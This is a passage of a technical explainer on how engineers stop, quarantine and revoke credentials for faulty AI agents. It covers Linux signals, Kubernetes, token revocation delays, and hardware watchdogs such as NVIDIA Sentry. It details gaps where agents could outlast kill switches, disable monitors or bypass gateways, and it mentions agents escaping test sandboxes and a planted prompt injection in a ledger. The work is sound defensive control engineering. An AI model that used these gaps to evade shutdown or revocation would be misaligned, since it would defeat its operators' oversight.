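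The verification is unusually thorough for a program of this size. Khan proved that a mathematical model of the rules never releases the same effect twice, never releases a rejected effect and never releases anything from a cancelled run. An exhaustive search of a limited version of the model covered about 75 million states and found no violations. To check that the actual program matches the model, Khan ran both on 12 million operations, compared the results after each one and found no difference.

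The work exposed two defects, both of which Khan fixed. In the first, resubmitting a held effect without the approval mark released the effect and left the old request open, so a later approval could release it again. In the second, rejecting an effect that had already gone out left the gate with a record that it was both released and rejected.

The proof depends on tools submitting their effects before acting and on keys staying the same when an action is repeated. It does not cover the operating system, the network software or how the three-copy version keeps its records in agreement. The framework results apply to particular open-source versions in mid-2026, and later releases may fix some failures or introduce others. A team can rerun the small test programs whenever it upgrades. One person wrote the gate, the tests and the study, so a trial by others in a working business would be stronger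 evidence that developers can route every consequential action through the gate.

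## What can the operating system and the network stop?

If a runtime can't stop one of its worker threads, the shop's engineers can end the whole process from outside. On Linux, which runs most servers, they do this with signals, numbered messages that one process sends to another through the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls every process's access to memory, files and the network.

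The signal SIGTERM is a request for a process to exit. The program can handle it with its own code, which makes an orderly stop possible, or ignore it. SIGKILL ends a process without running any more of its code, and SIGSTOP pauses it until the signal SIGCONT resumes it. No program can handle, block or ignore SIGKILL or SIGSTOP, so both work on a runtime that has hung.

SIGKILL can still take a while to end a process. The process may be waiting inside the kernel for a network disk that has stopped responding, and the kernel can't interrupt some of these waits. Meanwhile, the process runs none of its own code, but it stays in the process list. A "zombie", a process that has ended but whose parent hasn't yet collected its exit status, also stays in the list. An engineer who sees the refund agent in the list after a kill should check its state before concluding that the kill failed.

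The kernel also checks the sender's permissions. An ordinary account can signal only its own processes unless it has administrator rights or a narrower permission called CAP_KILL. If the shop's monitoring program runs under a separate ordinary account, its attempt to kill the agent returns an error. If it runs under the agent's account, it can kill the agent, but code in the agent can also kill the monitor. Running the monitor under a separate account with CAP_KILL avoids both problems.

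A permitted signal can still reach the wrong process, because Linux reuses process numbers. Suppose the monitor has recorded the refund agent as process 4120. The agent crashes, and the fraud-screening program starts under the same number. If the monitor then sends a kill signal to 4120, it kills the fraud-screening program. A process file descriptor prevents this because it is a handle to one particular process. A signal sent through it fails once that process has ended, even if another process now has its number. The monitor should obtain the handle when it starts the agent, since a handle opened later from an old number may already refer to the wrong program. The monitor can also use the handle to detect when the process ends.

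### Children and control groups

Killing a process leaves its children running. If the refund agent is killed after starting a script that e-mails customers, Linux gives the script a new parent and the script keeps sending. Engineers can instead signal a process group, a set of processes that usually started together, but children often leave the group. An interactive shell puts each command in its own group, and many background services leave theirs when they start so that closing a terminal doesn't end them. Listing the children and killing them one by one isn't reliable either, because a new child can start after the list is complete.

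Control groups solve this more cleanly, because a new process normally starts in its parent's control group and stays there when the parent dies. Since version 5.14, Linux can kill every process in a control group and its nested groups with a single operation, including processes that start during the kill. Another operation freezes the whole set. The kernel reports when the freeze is complete and whether a group still contains any live process, so the monitor can check the result.

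A frozen refund agent keeps its memory, files and connections, which suits a suspension or a quarantine. It also keeps its locks, so if the freeze comes halfway through a database update, a clerk correcting the same order may have to wait until the agent thaws or the database cancels the transaction. When the agent thaws, it continues from the exact instruction where it stopped, possibly the one before a payment, without rereading any policy. The gateway should therefore keep refusing its refunds until the runtime has fetched its current permissions.

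An agent's control group doesn't include processes that another service starts at the agent's request. If the agent asks the machine's scheduler to run a script at midnight, the script starts in the scheduler's group. The shop can deny the agent access to such services or have them record which delegation each job belongs to.

### Ending a container in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs containers across many machines, called nodes. It groups containers into pods, each holding one or more, and starts and stops them by pod. A program on each node, the kubelet, does the starting and stopping (Kubernetes calls it the node's agent, but it has nothing to do with AI). Suppose an engineer deletes the refund agent's pod.

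1. The Kubernetes API server, part of the cluster's control plane, records the deletion and a grace period, 30 seconds by default. The pod now appears as "Terminating".
2. The kubelet on the pod's node sees the change. If the developer has supplied a clean-up step, the kubelet runs it first, and the time it takes counts towards the grace period.
3. The kubelet has the container software send SIGTERM to the first process in each container. Meanwhile, the control plane stops directing new incoming requests to the pod.
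4. When the grace period runs out, the container software sends SIGKILL to whatever is left.
5. The kubelet reports that the containers have ended, and the API server removes its record of the pod.

The first three steps don't block outgoing calls. The agent can keep paying wrong refunds for up to half a minute, so the gateway should refuse them before anyone deletes the pod. An engineer can also shorten the grace period to one second. Forcing deletion with a grace period of zero looks faster, but it gives weaker evidence that the agent has stopped, because the API server removes the pod's record without waiting for the kubelet to confirm that the pod has terminated.

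Step 3 often fails because Linux doesn't deliver SIGTERM to the first process in a container unless that process has installed code to handle it. In many containers, the first process is a small shell script that starts the runtime. The script doesn't react to the signal or pass it on, so the runtime keeps working through the whole grace period, and SIGKILL may then end it halfway through a refund. The developer can have the script replace itself with the runtime, or start the container with a small program that forwards signals. The runtime also needs a handler that stops it from taking new refunds.

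Deleting an agent's pod may not stop the agent for long, because engineers usually run a long-lived program through a controller called a Deployment, which keeps a set number of pods running. When someone deletes one, the controller starts another, sometimes before the old one has exited. Killing the process directly on the node doesn't help either, since the kubelet normally restarts the container, at first within seconds and then after delays that grow to as much as five minutes. To stop the agent, the engineer should set the Deployment's pod count to zero. If the shop uses a tool that regularly resets the cluster to match stored settings, the stored count has to change too, or the tool will restart the agent.

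The hourly retry job probably runs under a different controller, a CronJob, which has its own "suspend" setting. This setting prevents future runs but doesn't end one already in progress. When somebody lifts the suspension, Kubernetes may immediately start a missed run, unless the job has a deadline for late starts.

### A node that is cut off

All of this depends on the kubelet receiving the order. If a network fault cuts a node off from the control plane, the node's containers keep running. The node may well still be able to reach the payments gateway, in which case the refund agent keeps issuing refunds.

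Kubernetes detects that the node has stopped responding in under a minute and, with default settings, waits about five more minutes before it marks the node's pods for deletion. It can't deliver that deletion to the node either. Meanwhile, the Deployment starts a replacement on a healthy node, so the shop has two refund agents. The old one stops only when the connection returns and the kubelet receives the deletion.

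A StatefulSet, a controller for programs that need a fixed identity, gives more protection because it doesn't replace a pod until the node confirms that the old one has gone. If an engineer forces the deletion, Kubernetes deletes its record of the old pod and starts the new one without waiting for that confirmation.

If a node doesn't respond, engineers need a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the kubelet. They can switch the machine off through the cloud provider's console or, on their own hardware, through its management port. If they can't, the gateway can refuse the agent's calls wherever they come from. Engineers should tell Kubernetes to treat the node as out of service only after confirming that the machine is off.

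### Cutting the connections

A quarantine blocks a process's network traffic but leaves the process running. In Kubernetes, engineers can do this with network policies, which define what a pod may connect to. If the cluster's network software does not support these policies, Kubernetes still accepts them, but they have no effect.

Policies are also additive, so if one allows the refund agent to reach the payments gateway, adding a second that allows nothing does not block the connection. An engineer has to remove the first policy or change the pod's label so that the policy no longer selects it. But a pod that no policy selects may connect anywhere, so a quarantine policy for the new label must exist before the label changes.

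Relabelling often detaches the pod from its Deployment as well, because the Deployment finds its pods by label. The controller will then no longer delete the pod that the investigators want to examine, but it will start a new refund agent to replace it. The engineer therefore relabels the pod first, then sets the Deployment's replica count to zero to remove the replacement. In the opposite order, Kubernetes would delete the original pod along with everything in its memory.

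A new firewall block may not stop traffic on connections that are already open. Many firewalls start with a rule that allows all traffic on established connections, so a block placed below it affects only new ones. In Kubernetes, the network software determines whether a changed policy applies to existing connections. This matters for the shop because runtimes commonly keep one connection to the gateway open and send multiple refunds over it. The engineers should place the block above the rule for established connections, or close the open connections, and then test both an old connection and a new one.

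The agent may have other ways out. A firewall rule for the older internet addresses (IPv4) doesn't cover the newer ones (IPv6). Kubernetes network policies don't block traffic between a pod and its node, and another internal service might forward requests for the agent. Blocking all traffic and then permitting what the investigation needs is safer than listing destinations to block.

The quarantine should leave some connections open, because cutting them all would also cut off the agent's logs and the shop's means of sending instructions to the runtime. A log collector on the node can read the agent's output from disk and send it on, and a single incoming route can admit the investigators' machine. The agent's account shouldn't be able to change either one. Recent versions of Kubernetes can also save a checkpoint, a copy of a running container with its memory, if the container software supports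 it. The copy may include access tokens and customers' details, so the shop should guard it as it guards passwords.

### Where should the controller sit?

IT Brew asks whether agents that have escaped their bounds could also turn off a kill switch. For an ordinary agent process, that depends on its account's rights. The account should not be able to signal the monitor, move its own processes to another control group, change the firewall or alter Kubernetes objects. Access to Kubernetes objects is easy to overlook, because Kubernetes by default gives each pod a token for the API server. If the refund agent's token has the right to change Deployments, a faulty clean-up routine in the agent could set its number of replicas back from zero to one. The engineers should remove the token if the agent doesn't need it. They should also not give the container administrator rights over the node or access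 to the service that launches containers, because either would let code inside the container undo most of the controls in this section.

NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes a runtime that gives each agent a sandbox, with kernel controls on files and networks that stay in place when the agent runs generated code or starts child processes. A supervisor outside the agent's workload checks every outbound request. It can distinguish a read from a write to the same service, so the support manager could block refunds while still letting the agent look up orders.

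The supervisor also keeps the real credentials and inserts them only after a request has passed its checks. This would help with one of the four things that survived the kill in the shop. If the retry job had copied its token from inside such a sandbox, it would have got a stand-in that the payment company wouldn't accept. It would then have needed its own credentials, which the shop could list and revoke separately.

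### A watchdog on separate hardware

OpenShell's controls still depend on the machine's kernel. If code in the sandbox gained control of the kernel, for example through a software flaw, it could remove those controls. NVIDIA (2026) refers to several AI laboratories whose agents broke out of test environments, and argues that agents need security controls that are independent of the agents themselves. Its reference design, announced on 28 September, adds a watchdog called Sentry, which runs on a BlueField-4, a data processing unit that uses its own processor to handle a server's network traffic and security.

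*NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes one NVIDIA design in which the BlueField-4 sits between an agent and its model. Cutting that connection has the same limits as a refusal by the model's developer, and leaves the retry job running. In NVIDIA's Rubin platform, according to the company, the data processing unit controls all of a compute node's network traffic, and operators set the policies through a separate port. Such a unit could also cut off the retry job if the job ran on that node.

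According to NVIDIA, Sentry inspects an agent's requests and the responses, verifies its identity and enforces rules on which data, tools and services it may use. NVIDIA says that agents that try to leave their software boundary are quarantined within milliseconds, and that monitoring and enforcement on BlueField continue even if the host machine is compromised. It also claims that its security software detects threats up to 1,000 times faster than software-only methods that install no monitoring program on the host. The separation from the host is plausible because BlueField is a second processor, but the speeds need independent testing.

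Milliseconds also matter less to the shop than they seem to. The refund agent never tries to leave its boundary. It makes permitted, correctly formed calls about the wrong orders, so a watchdog that looks for forbidden destinations or missing permissions would find nothing wrong. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* says that specialised AI models can help Sentry detect unusual behaviour, but that it is an open question whether Sentry can reliably catch everything unwanted. The wrong refunds continue until a customer or a clerk complains and the manager acts, and that delay matters more. Sentry could then carry out her quarantine even if the host had stopped responding.

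The shop probably couldn't install Sentry anyway. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* describes it as optional, and it needs NVIDIA's hardware. A business that rents its machines would have to find a cloud company that offers it. A small company could start with OpenShell, which is open-source and which developers can extend to other makers' processors.

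| Action | What it covers | Common fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGTERM | One process, if its program responds | A start-up script receives the signal and doesn't pass it on | Forward signals, and write a handler that takes no new work |
| SIGKILL | One process | Children survive, or the number now belongs to another program | Kill the control group; use a process file descriptor |
| Freeze a control group | Every process in the group | The agent thaws and completes an old payment | Keep refusing its calls until it has fetched its current permissions |
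| Kill a control group | Every process in the group, including new children | Jobs that another service started are outside the group | Find them by delegation and end them separately |
| Delete a pod | The containers in that pod | The controller starts a replacement | Set the controller's number to zero |
| Delete a pod on a node that is cut off | Nothing until the node reconnects | The old agent and its replacement both run | Switch the machine off, or refuse its calls at the gateway |
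| Block the network | Traffic that the rules match | Open connections and older permissions still work | Close connections, remove the permissions, test old and new routes |
| Quarantine through Sentry | Traffic through the data processing unit | A wrong but permitted action triggers nothing | Let a person order the quarantine |

### Requests that have already left

Freezing or killing the refund agent does not recall a request that a database or remote service has accepted, and it may not recall one that is still on the machine. When a program sends data, the kernel copies it into a buffer. If the program is then killed, Linux by default closes its connections but still tries to send the buffered data, so a refund request can leave the machine after the process that wrote it has ended.

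A database can also finish a command after the agent that sent it has been killed. If an agent sends a PostgreSQL database one command that marks 3,000 orders as refunded, and an engineer kills the agent a second later, PostgreSQL still completes the update and saves it, because by default it doesn't check during a command whether the client is still connected. If the agent had instead opened a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together, and been killed before committing it, the database would undo the changes once it detected the closed connection.

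If the engineer blocked the network instead, the database might not detect the lost connection for a long time. A firewall that silently discards packets also discards the message that would close the connection, and Linux by default waits two hours before checking whether an idle connection still works. Until then, the transaction can hold its locks and keep the clerks from correcting those orders.

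The engineers therefore have to stop the work at the database as well. An administrator can list the agent account's sessions, cancel their running commands and close the sessions. This is another reason to give the agent and the retry job separate accounts. Closing a session undoes an open transaction, but not a change already committed.

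## How quickly does revoking a credential take effect?

When the support manager revokes the refund agent's token, the retry job's copy should stop working too, because it is the same string. How soon both copies stop working depends on how the gateway checks tokens.

Some tokens are self-contained. The authorisation server writes into the token who holds it, what it permits and when it expires, and then signs it. The gateway can check the signature and expiry by itself, which is fast and works even when the authorisation server is down. But revoking the token doesn't change its contents, so the gateway will still accept it until it expires. Likewise, if the token contains the £200 refund limit, lowering the limit to £50 has no effect until the agent gets a new token.

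Other tokens only refer to a record at the authorisation server. The gateway has to query the server to find out what each token permits, and the server can respond that the token is no longer valid.

### What a revocation request does

OAuth 2.0, the most common standard for giving software limited access to a service, has two kinds of token. The agent presents an access token with each call and uses a refresh token to get a new access token when the old one expires. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines how a client asks the server to revoke either kind. It requires the server to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends support for revoking access tokens.

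If an engineer revokes only the refund agent's access token, the server may leave the refresh token valid, and the agent can then use it to get a new access token. Revoking the refresh token is safer. If the server supports revoking access tokens, it should then also invalidate those issued from the same grant. If the server doesn't invalidate them, the current access token works until it expires.

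The server returns a success reply both when it has revoked the token and when it doesn't recognise it, since an invalid token needs no revoking. An engineer who pastes the token with one character missing therefore gets a success reply while the real token still works. The engineer can check by making a harmless call with the old token and seeing whether the gateway refuses it.

The server also accepts a revocation request only from the client to which it issued the token. The control plane therefore can't revoke the refund agent's token with just a copy of it. It also needs the agent's client credentials or access to the server's administrative controls, which the shop should arrange before an emergency.

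### Asking the issuer

*OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardises how the gateway checks a token with the authorisation server. The gateway sends the token, and the server returns whether it is active and, if so, what it permits. Before responding, the server must check everything that applies to the token, including its expiry, any revocation and whether this gateway may accept it. If the server can't determine the token's state, it should report the token as inactive, so that the gateway refuses the call.

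An "inactive" reply doesn't include a reason. The token may have expired, somebody may have revoked it, or the gateway may lack permission to ask about it. The retry job therefore can't use this reply to decide whether to drop a refund or try again later. It needs the control plane's record of the revocation.

Sending a query on every call adds traffic and a short delay, so the standard lets the gateway store and reuse the reply, at the risk of accepting a revoked token. If the reply includes the token's expiry time, the gateway must not reuse it after that time. A system that protects something very sensitive can turn off storage. For a shop that pays a few refunds a minute, the extra traffic would hardly matter.

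### The longest possible exposure

Three delays add up after the manager orders the revocation:

longest exposure = delivery time + remaining life of the token or stored reply + clock allowance

Delivery time runs from the manager's click until the authorisation server records the revocation on all its machines. Until then, the agent can still renew its token. In the worst case, it does so just before the record changes, and the new token lasts for its full lifetime. Gateways also commonly accept a token for a short time after it expires, because their clocks may differ from the issuer's. The clock allowance is this grace period plus any time by which the gateway's clock is slow.

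Suppose an agent makes 10 calls a second, its tokens last 300 seconds and the gateway allows 60 seconds for clock differences. After the server records the revocation, the gateway may accept calls for up to 360 more seconds, or up to 3,600 calls. If the revocation took 20 seconds to reach the server, the agent could make another 200 calls during that delay.

This is an upper limit. If the agent renews its token only when the old one expires, a revocation at a random moment leaves 150 seconds of token life on average, or about 2,100 calls with the same clock allowance.

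| How the gateway checks | Longest wait, delivery time aside | Calls at 10 a second |
|---|---|---|
| By itself; tokens last 300 seconds, clock allowance 60 | 360 seconds | 3,600 |
| By itself; tokens last 30 seconds, clock allowance 60 | 90 seconds | 900 |
| By itself; tokens last 30 seconds, clock allowance 5 | 35 seconds | 350 |
| Asks the issuer and reuses the reply for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 300 |
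| Asks the issuer on every call | None | No new calls |

Cutting the token's life from 300 seconds to 30 reduces the exposure only to a quarter, because the clock allowance stays the same. It also requires ten times as many renewals and stops legitimate refunds sooner if the authorisation server fails. Long tasks need to renew their tokens, as *Identity Management for Agentic AI* points out, so short token lives limit exposure only if revocation also blocks renewal.

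If there are several gateways, a revoked credential remains usable until the slowest one stops accepting it. If one stored reply depends on another, for example because the authorisation server reads from a copy that updates every 20 seconds, the two delays add up. A limit on the number of operations, such as the twenty refunds suggested earlier, caps the damage however long the delay is.

### Tokens derived for sub-agents

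The calculation so far covers one token, but an agent may have used that token to obtain others. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a client can exchange one token for another, usually with narrower permissions or for a different service. The refund agent could exchange its token for one that only lets a sub-agent read order records. The new token can name both the party whose authority it represents and the party using it, so the logs can distinguish them.

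The exchange is a one-time event that creates no tight link between the two tokens. Jones and colleagues say that it may be desirable to pass a revocation on to the new token, but whether this happens depends on the system. Suppose the refund agent's token has 100 seconds left and the server gives the sub-agent a token that lasts an hour. If the manager revokes the first token, the sub-agent may be able to read customers' orders for the rest of the hour. Its access could last longer if the server lets it exchange its own token again, because that token would still be valid.

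The server can prevent this by never letting a derived token outlive its source. It can also record the source of each derived token, refuse further exchanges once the source is revoked, and report the derived tokens as inactive. A gateway that checks tokens without contacting the server won't receive that report, so the expiry limit is still necessary.

The standard expects that a server will typically not issue a refresh token when a client exchanges one temporary credential for another, but it allows one when the client needs access after the original credential is no longer valid. Some overnight jobs need this, and an operator should know which ones, because revoking the original credential may not stop them.

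### Telling the gateway about a revocation

If the gateway receives notice of a revocation, it doesn't have to wait for the token to expire. The Shared Signals Framework delivers these notices asynchronously, so the sender doesn't wait for each receiver to act. Tulshibagwale (2025), in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*, explains that the sender and receiver can agree on which events to send, about whom and by what method, and can verify that the connection works. Tulshibagwale co-wrote the standards and was writing for a company that supports them.

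The events come from the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP). The OpenID Foundation intends them to let receivers reduce access for "human or robotic users", devices, sessions and applications, so they can in principle cover an AI agent. A "session revoked" event signals that a session has ended. In an example from the OpenID Foundation (2025), it identifies a user, a device and a customer organisation, and includes the time and separate explanations for the administrator and the user. A "token claims change" event signals that information in a token has changed, which would suit the lower refund limit.

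When the gateway receives a "session revoked" event, it should delete any stored replies about that session and add the session's tokens to a list of refused tokens. The list must survive a restart, and each entry must stay on it until the token has expired and the clock allowance has passed. The longest exposure is then the time the event takes to arrive plus the time the gateway takes to apply it. If the event gets lost, the token's expiry still limits the exposure, so the shop shouldn't issue longer-lived tokens just because events usually arrive quickly.

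The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) covers revoked sessions, changed credentials and, in its July version, changes in whether a device meets a company's rules. A product can comply without supporting all of these, so a buyer should ask whether it supports the "session revoked" event and test it with an agent's session.

### Accepting a request and completing it

An incident team may want to revoke all the tokens issued for a person's account without finding each one. *Global Token Revocation*, a draft by Parecki (2026), proposes a standard request for this. A security tool or a company's login service sends the authorisation server an identifier for the user. The server must then revoke all the user's refresh tokens and require a new login before issuing any more tokens. It should also invalidate access tokens, though Parecki acknowledges that this may not be technically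 feasible.

The server's success reply means only that it has accepted the request and begun the revocation. Some tokens may still work, and a server can send the reply without revoking access tokens at all. The February version adds an optional "session revoked" event, which the server can send to the caller once it has revoked all the user's tokens and enforced the new login. A server that can't invalidate self-contained tokens would have to wait for them to expire before it could truthfully send that event.

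The draft is one person's proposal and has no formal standing at the IETF. Parecki last revised it on 24 February 2026, and it expired in August. It applies to people's accounts, not separate agent identities. If the refund agent works under the manager's account, the request would cover the agent's tokens, but it would also log her out everywhere and disable her reporting agent. If an agent runs overnight, nobody is there to log in again. Cutting off the whole account may be right during an incident, but it's a poor way to stop one faulty agent.

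*Identity Management for Agentic AI* lists Microsoft's Entra Agent ID among the newer products that manage agents' own identities. A company that uses Entra Agent ID should revoke a test agent's credential and measure how long the agent keeps access to each service it can reach.

### Keys, shared accounts and open sessions

Many services still use a static API key, a secret string with no built-in expiry, so its remaining life in the formula is unlimited. The key works until somebody disables it at the service, and removing it from the agent's settings leaves any other copies usable. If the agent may have leaked the key, an engineer should disable it first and then repair the legitimate programs that used it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes systems that instead issue programs short-lived identities and replace them automatically. These systems work well inside one company,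 but a payment company that cannot see the shop's machines may have no reason to trust the identities they issue.

A shared account can also delay the decision to revoke. If disabling one key would stop the fraud-screening agent along with the refund agent, the manager may hesitate, and the minutes she spends deciding add to the delays in the formula.

A session opened before the revocation may also stay open afterwards, because some services check a credential only when a client connects. Changing the order database's password stops new logins, but an administrator still has to close the agent's existing sessions, as after a kill. Where possible, the service should also check the agent's authority on each request or limit how long a session can last.

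Revocation can't take back information either. Zhou and Zhang note that a stored result can remain available after access to its source ends. If the sub-agent has already copied customers' addresses into a file, revoking its access to the order records doesn't delete that copy. The shop has to find the file and restrict access to it.

### Keeping the credential away from the agent

One intermediary, the OpenShell supervisor, keeps real credentials out of the agent's sandbox. Zhou and Zhang describe others. MiniScope handles an agent's requests for a session without showing the agent any reusable credential. In SUDP, a user approves a standard description of one operation, and a custodian checks the approval before carrying out the operation.

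An engineer can cut off the refund agent in such a system by changing the intermediary's rule. The payment company's credential can stay valid for other programs, and the delays in the exposure formula no longer apply between the shop and the payment company. As with SoundGate, this works only for calls that pass through the intermediary, and an outage there stops all of those calls. A program that reads the payment key from an old settings file can bypass the intermediary. An intermediary that holds many credentials is also a valuable target for attackers.

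The gateway itself can be the intermediary. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* suggests that a gateway accept a modern token identifying the agent and exchange it for the simple key that an older service requires. The older service needs no changes, and the agent never receives the key.

A revocable handle narrows this further. The agent gets a reference that only a monitor between the agent and its tools can interpret, and the monitor can remove the reference as soon as the reason for granting it no longer applies.

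| | Secret copied into the agent | Credential held by an intermediary | Revocable handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent has | A working token or key | Permission to ask the intermediary | A reference for one resource and one kind of action |
| What revocation changes | The issuer's record, and later each service's decision | The intermediary's rule | The monitor's list of valid handles |
| What may still work | Copies, until they expire or somebody disables them | Routes around the intermediary | Tools outside the monitor, and calls it has already allowed |
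| Main cost | Tracing the copies | An outage blocks every call | Writing rules for each task, and some unfinished work |

### PORTICO

Santos-Grueiro (2026) built such a monitor for coding agents, called PORTICO, and published the tests in June in *Lingering Authority*. Before a task begins, somebody writes a contract stating which files the agent may use from the start, which it may request and what ends that permission. In one example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to a program, which involves a second file.

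1. The agent can edit the main file and run its tests, but has no access to the second file.
2. It requests access. PORTICO finds a rule in the contract that allows it and issues a handle for the file. The agent could not have created this rule by asking.
3. The agent edits the second file through the handle.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO withdraws the handle. It saw the test result itself, so the agent can neither keep nor end the permission by claiming that the work is done.
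5. If the agent tries the old handle again, PORTICO refuses the call before it has any effect.

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed the task in all ten runs. In every run, PORTICO refused the agent's later attempt to reread the file, while the other version allowed it.

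In six scripted attempts to write through an old handle, PORTICO blocked all six writes, and the version without revocation allowed them all. The result was the same in six cases where the coding model Qwen3-Coder 30B was instructed to reuse an expired permission. Those cases covered file changes, version-control changes and network connections.

The perfect scores follow largely from the design, since one version removes the handle and the other keeps it. They show that the mechanism works on these cases but don't measure how often agents misuse old permissions. The samples are small, and Santos-Grueiro treats repeated runs of one case as checks on reproducibility, not as independent evidence.

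A third version showed the agent a much wider range of possible actions but checked handles in the same way as PORTICO. It also blocked all six uses of old permissions, so the check before the action was enough to prevent the effects. Hiding unavailable actions might still reduce wasted attempts, but the results were mixed. In one set of 20 runs, PORTICO blocked 67 forbidden proposals and the wider version blocked 84. In a smaller set, PORTICO blocked 48 and the wider version blocked 39.

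Withdrawing permissions made the agent less likely to finish its tasks. On tasks that needed temporary access, it finished 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 of 185 with a fixed list of allowed tools. In supplementary tests on real software projects, it succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, while the version without revocation succeeded in all 42. Some contracts ended access too early or gave no way to restore it, and some models didn't request it again. An unfinished edit is easy to notice and retry, but for refunds the shop would also need to alert a clerk when an expired handle leaves a customer waiting.

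These experiments didn't measure how quickly a revocation spreads. PORTICO handled one request at a time and applied each withdrawal before considering the next request, with no second gateway to inform. With several calls running at once, a withdrawal could arrive after PORTICO has allowed a call but before the tool acts. Santos-Grueiro says such a system must either put the two events in order or check the handle again immediately before the tool acts.

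## How can a gateway go on accepting revoked authority?

PORTICO could apply each withdrawal before the next request because it was the only component that checked requests. A company with many agents usually has several enforcement points, and each keeps its own copy of the agents' permissions so that it can respond quickly. When the support manager revokes the refund agent's delegation, every copy has to be updated. A gateway that misses the update will go on allowing refunds, and its logs will show nothing that looks like an error because its copy still permits them.

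How many copies there are, and what each one covers, depends on where the shop places its checks.

### Where to place the check

*Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (Michalak, 2026) compares four positions. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the IETF, and it describes a design without testing it. The April version was due to expire on 16 October. In this design, an agent carries a signed envelope that lists what it may do in a session, and a process outside the agent checks every call against the envelope before forwarding it.

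| Position | What it can read | What can bypass it | What stops if it fails | How it learns of a policy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gateway in front of certain tools | Every call to those tools, including the amount of a refund | Shell commands, and programs that contact the payment company directly | Those tools, for every agent | Each copy of the gateway needs an instruction |
| Sidecar beside each agent | Calls from that agent to other services, whatever the protocol | Actions inside the agent's own process | One agent's calls | Every sidecar needs an instruction |
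| Outbound network gateway | The destination of all outgoing traffic, but often not its contents | Work that sends nothing out, such as writing a local file | All outside calls from every agent behind it | Each copy needs an instruction, and must close or recheck open connections |
| Check at the tool | The full request, whichever route it took | Other tools that can produce the same effect | That tool | The tool's operator, possibly another company, has to apply the change |

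A failed sidecar affects one agent, while a failed gateway can stop refunds for all of them. But sidecars create more copies to update. If the shop had forty agents, a lower refund limit would have to reach forty sidecars instead of two gateway copies, and any of the sidecars could fail to receive it.

Michalak rates the outbound gateway as the strongest of the four boundaries because it covers every protocol. But Silverlock cautions in *The Agent Access Model* that the network can usually read only the traffic's destination and some connection details. Suppose the refund agent looks up old payments and makes new ones over the same encrypted connection. An outbound gateway that can't decrypt the traffic has to allow both or block both, so it can cut the agent off but can't enforce a £50 limit.

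*The Agent Access Model*, a design that the network company Cloudflare published in August 2026, also without measurements, uses one check in the agent's runtime and another on the outgoing network. The runtime check can distinguish reading a record from changing it and can restrict the details of a call. The network check also covers child processes that never use the runtime's tools. If a runtime fault lets through a call to a forbidden destination, the network check should still block it. But both checks use the same record of the current policy, so Silverlock requires them to refuse actions when that record is unavailable.

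The two designs differ in how they treat the runtime, the code that runs an agent's tools. Michalak treats it as untrusted and wants every check in a separate process. Khan's tests partly support this, because runtimes often failed to restrain their own tools. A check in the runtime is still worth having for the detail it can read, as long as a separate check outside it can refuse the same payment.

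For payments, Michalak recommends adding a rule of "no receipt, no action", under which the payment service processes an agent's request only if a signed receipt shows that a gateway allowed it. This would block the retry job even if an engineer had set it up to bypass the gateway. A payment company is unlikely to change its service for one shop, but the shop can get much the same result by using an intermediary that alone holds the credential for that service.

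### A kill switch that started at the gateway

The position of the check also determines what a commercial "kill switch" can do. On 3 November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike launched one in its product Falcon Guardian. The announcement says that a defender can terminate an agent "where it runs", but its list of features says that the product stops the agent "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint" (the machine running the agent).

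According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), the version of the kill switch on sale blocks an agent's access to its models through a connected gateway. CrowdStrike gave no date for termination on the endpoint. At the end of November, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that it would bring the switch to NVIDIA's OpenShell, where defenders could terminate agents inside the sandbox, but warned that unreleased features may change or may not become available everywhere. Neither announcement describes endpoint termination as already available to customers.

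If the November version were used on the refund agent, it would have the same limits as a refusal by the model's developer. The support manager would still have to withdraw the refund permission at the payments gateway and pause the retry job.

In a September release, CrowdStrike called the endpoint the only enforcement point with complete visibility of what an agent executes. The company sells endpoint software, but the claim has some merit, because a program on the machine can observe local files and child processes that never send anything through a gateway. It can't observe what the delivery company's agent does on the delivery company's machines. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists similar products, including ones from Straiker, JetStream Security and Trust3 AI. A buyer can compare them by asking which component refuses the call and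 which routes let the agent bypass that component.

### How a gateway's copy goes out of date

Michalak's envelope includes a digest of the policy under which the control plane issued it. The gateway rejects the envelope if this digest differs from that of the current policy. When the manager lowers the refund limit from £200 to £50, every envelope issued before the change should therefore fail at the next call.

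However, the gateway can only compare the digest against the policy it has. If the new policy never arrived, both digests are old, so they match and the gateway allows a £150 refund.

In this design, a central registry sends revocations separately, as numbered updates. If the updates stop arriving, the gateway can tell only from the age of its stored list. Once the list is older than a set limit, the gateway must mark the receipts it issues as "degraded". A refund can still go through unless the payment service rejects degraded receipts or the operator has set the gateway to refuse calls when it can't get current information.

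Cloudflare's design avoids some of this uncertainty by making the agent wait. It removes some of an agent's permissions before the agent receives protected data. The runtime holds the data back while each enforcement point stops using the old permissions, clears its stored decisions and acknowledges the new version number. The runtime also cancels or finishes old work, and the network closes or rechecks open connections. If any acknowledgement is missing, the agent doesn't get the data.

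Silverlock illustrates this with an invented accounting agent that fetches a report from a payment processor and compares it with two ledgers. Before the agent receives the report, it loses access to the processor's support desk. One ledger contains hostile text telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, but the runtime blocks the attempt, and the network also blocks a direct connection.

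When a person orders a revocation, there is no data to hold back, but the shop could use the same sequence by holding the agent's new calls until every gateway has acknowledged the change. The shop would then have to decide whose acknowledgement counts.

### Six stages of a revocation

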